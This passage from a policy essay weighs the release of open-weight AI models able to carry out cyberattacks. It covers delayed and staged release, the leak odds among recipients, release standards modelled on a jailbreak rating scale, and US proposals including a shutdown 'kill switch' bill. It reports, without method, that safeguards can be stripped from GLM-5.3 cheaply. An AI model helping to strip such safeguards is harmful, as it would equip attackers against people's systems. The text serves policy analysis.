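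Lambert and Xu's point about competition is strong, and it is supported by the House committees' own finding that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well. Their main figure, more than $8 trillion of economic benefit from open source, is less persuasive because it covers ordinary software, most of it written before open-weight models existed. They also argue that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix problems. This is true of the code around a model, but fixing published weights doesn't change the copy an attacker has already downloaded.

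Nobody has a good estimate of $b$. In the illustration, withholding would prevent $91 million of the extra $182 million of damage a month, because half of the attackers could switch. For a model with as many downloads as GLM-5.3, about 410,000 a month, the loss to honest users would cancel that benefit if each download were worth $222 to someone with no equally good alternative. The true value could easily be much higher or lower, since many downloads are automatic and one download by a hosting company can serve thousands of people.

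### Between release and a ban

A developer can delay publishing the weights to give defenders time to use the model first. The benefit can outlast the delay, because flaws that defenders have fixed stay fixed. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to achieve much of this. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to patch, and organisations took a median of 43 days to install patches for flaws under attack. Together, these times suggest a delay of at least two months.

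Promising to withhold the weights until defenders have finished would be risky, because open-source maintainers are so far behind on the flaws already reported to them that the wait might never end. A fixed release date gives everyone something to plan around. Defenders also need access to the model during the wait, or the delay won't help them find more flaws to fix.

Developers can also stage access by giving the weights to some people first. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that in future some weights might go only to verified users with an approved purpose, much as some medical databases do now. This would suit a hospital that needs to keep its data in-house. The difficulty is that one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make the weights public. If each of $n$ recipients has an independent chance $p$ of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

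$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. Releasing the weights in stages therefore works for a small group and a limited period. Staged access to a hosted model can include far more people.

A third approach, which Petropoulos and colleagues support, is to set shared standards under which more capable models face stricter requirements before release. They point out that OpenAI alone decided whether gpt-oss was safe enough, using its own framework, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without comparable tests. An outside standard would at least make it possible to compare such decisions.

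A release standard could borrow a useful idea from Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The scale starts with how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A release standard could likewise compare a new model with the best open one. A model that trailed GLM-5.3 would pass easily, while one that reliably completed attacks on defended networks that no open model could manage would have to wait. The standard would need regular updating, and it would depend on tests that can miss a model's real ability, as the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 did.

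### What people want governments to do

Uren wrote in June that trying to keep dangerous models from malicious users is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. He thinks they should therefore spend less effort on export bans and strict safeguards and more on securing computer systems.

He is right that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, but his conclusion goes further than the evidence. Even in the autumn, no open model had matched Mythos 5 at building exploits. The months before one does are useful to defenders with access to closed models, so even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

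AISI says that releasing highly capable hacking models creates a persistent and irreversible risk, but that open models also have real benefits. It has not called for a ban. It thinks no current method guarantees safety, but that combining methods across training, safeguards, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk.

The chairs of the House committees are more alarmed. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) focuses on American companies' use of Chinese models. The full report also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars, and that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive tasks in critical infrastructure, and building American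 open models to compete with them (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

Those steps could make the United States less dependent on China, but they would do little to stop attackers, because attackers don't follow procurement rules. The proposal for American open models could increase the hacking risk if those models were better than the Chinese ones. The chairs evidently don't regard hacking skill as a reason to give up on open weights altogether.

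The Washington Examiner's July opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) said that the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit open models, and that most of Silicon Valley was opposed. But most of the bills whose outlines are public would do neither. One, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

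The closest proposal to a ban is a draft bill that senators were negotiating in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would let the government stop the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and let developers challenge the decision in court. No text was public at the time. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said its purpose was to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes and did not mention hacking. Anthropic supports such a power if the law sets out a fair and transparent process, which it said the June order lacked. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would also gain if the government used the power mainly against open ones.

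Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop a closed model but not downloaded copies of an open one. Export controls have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still help after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.
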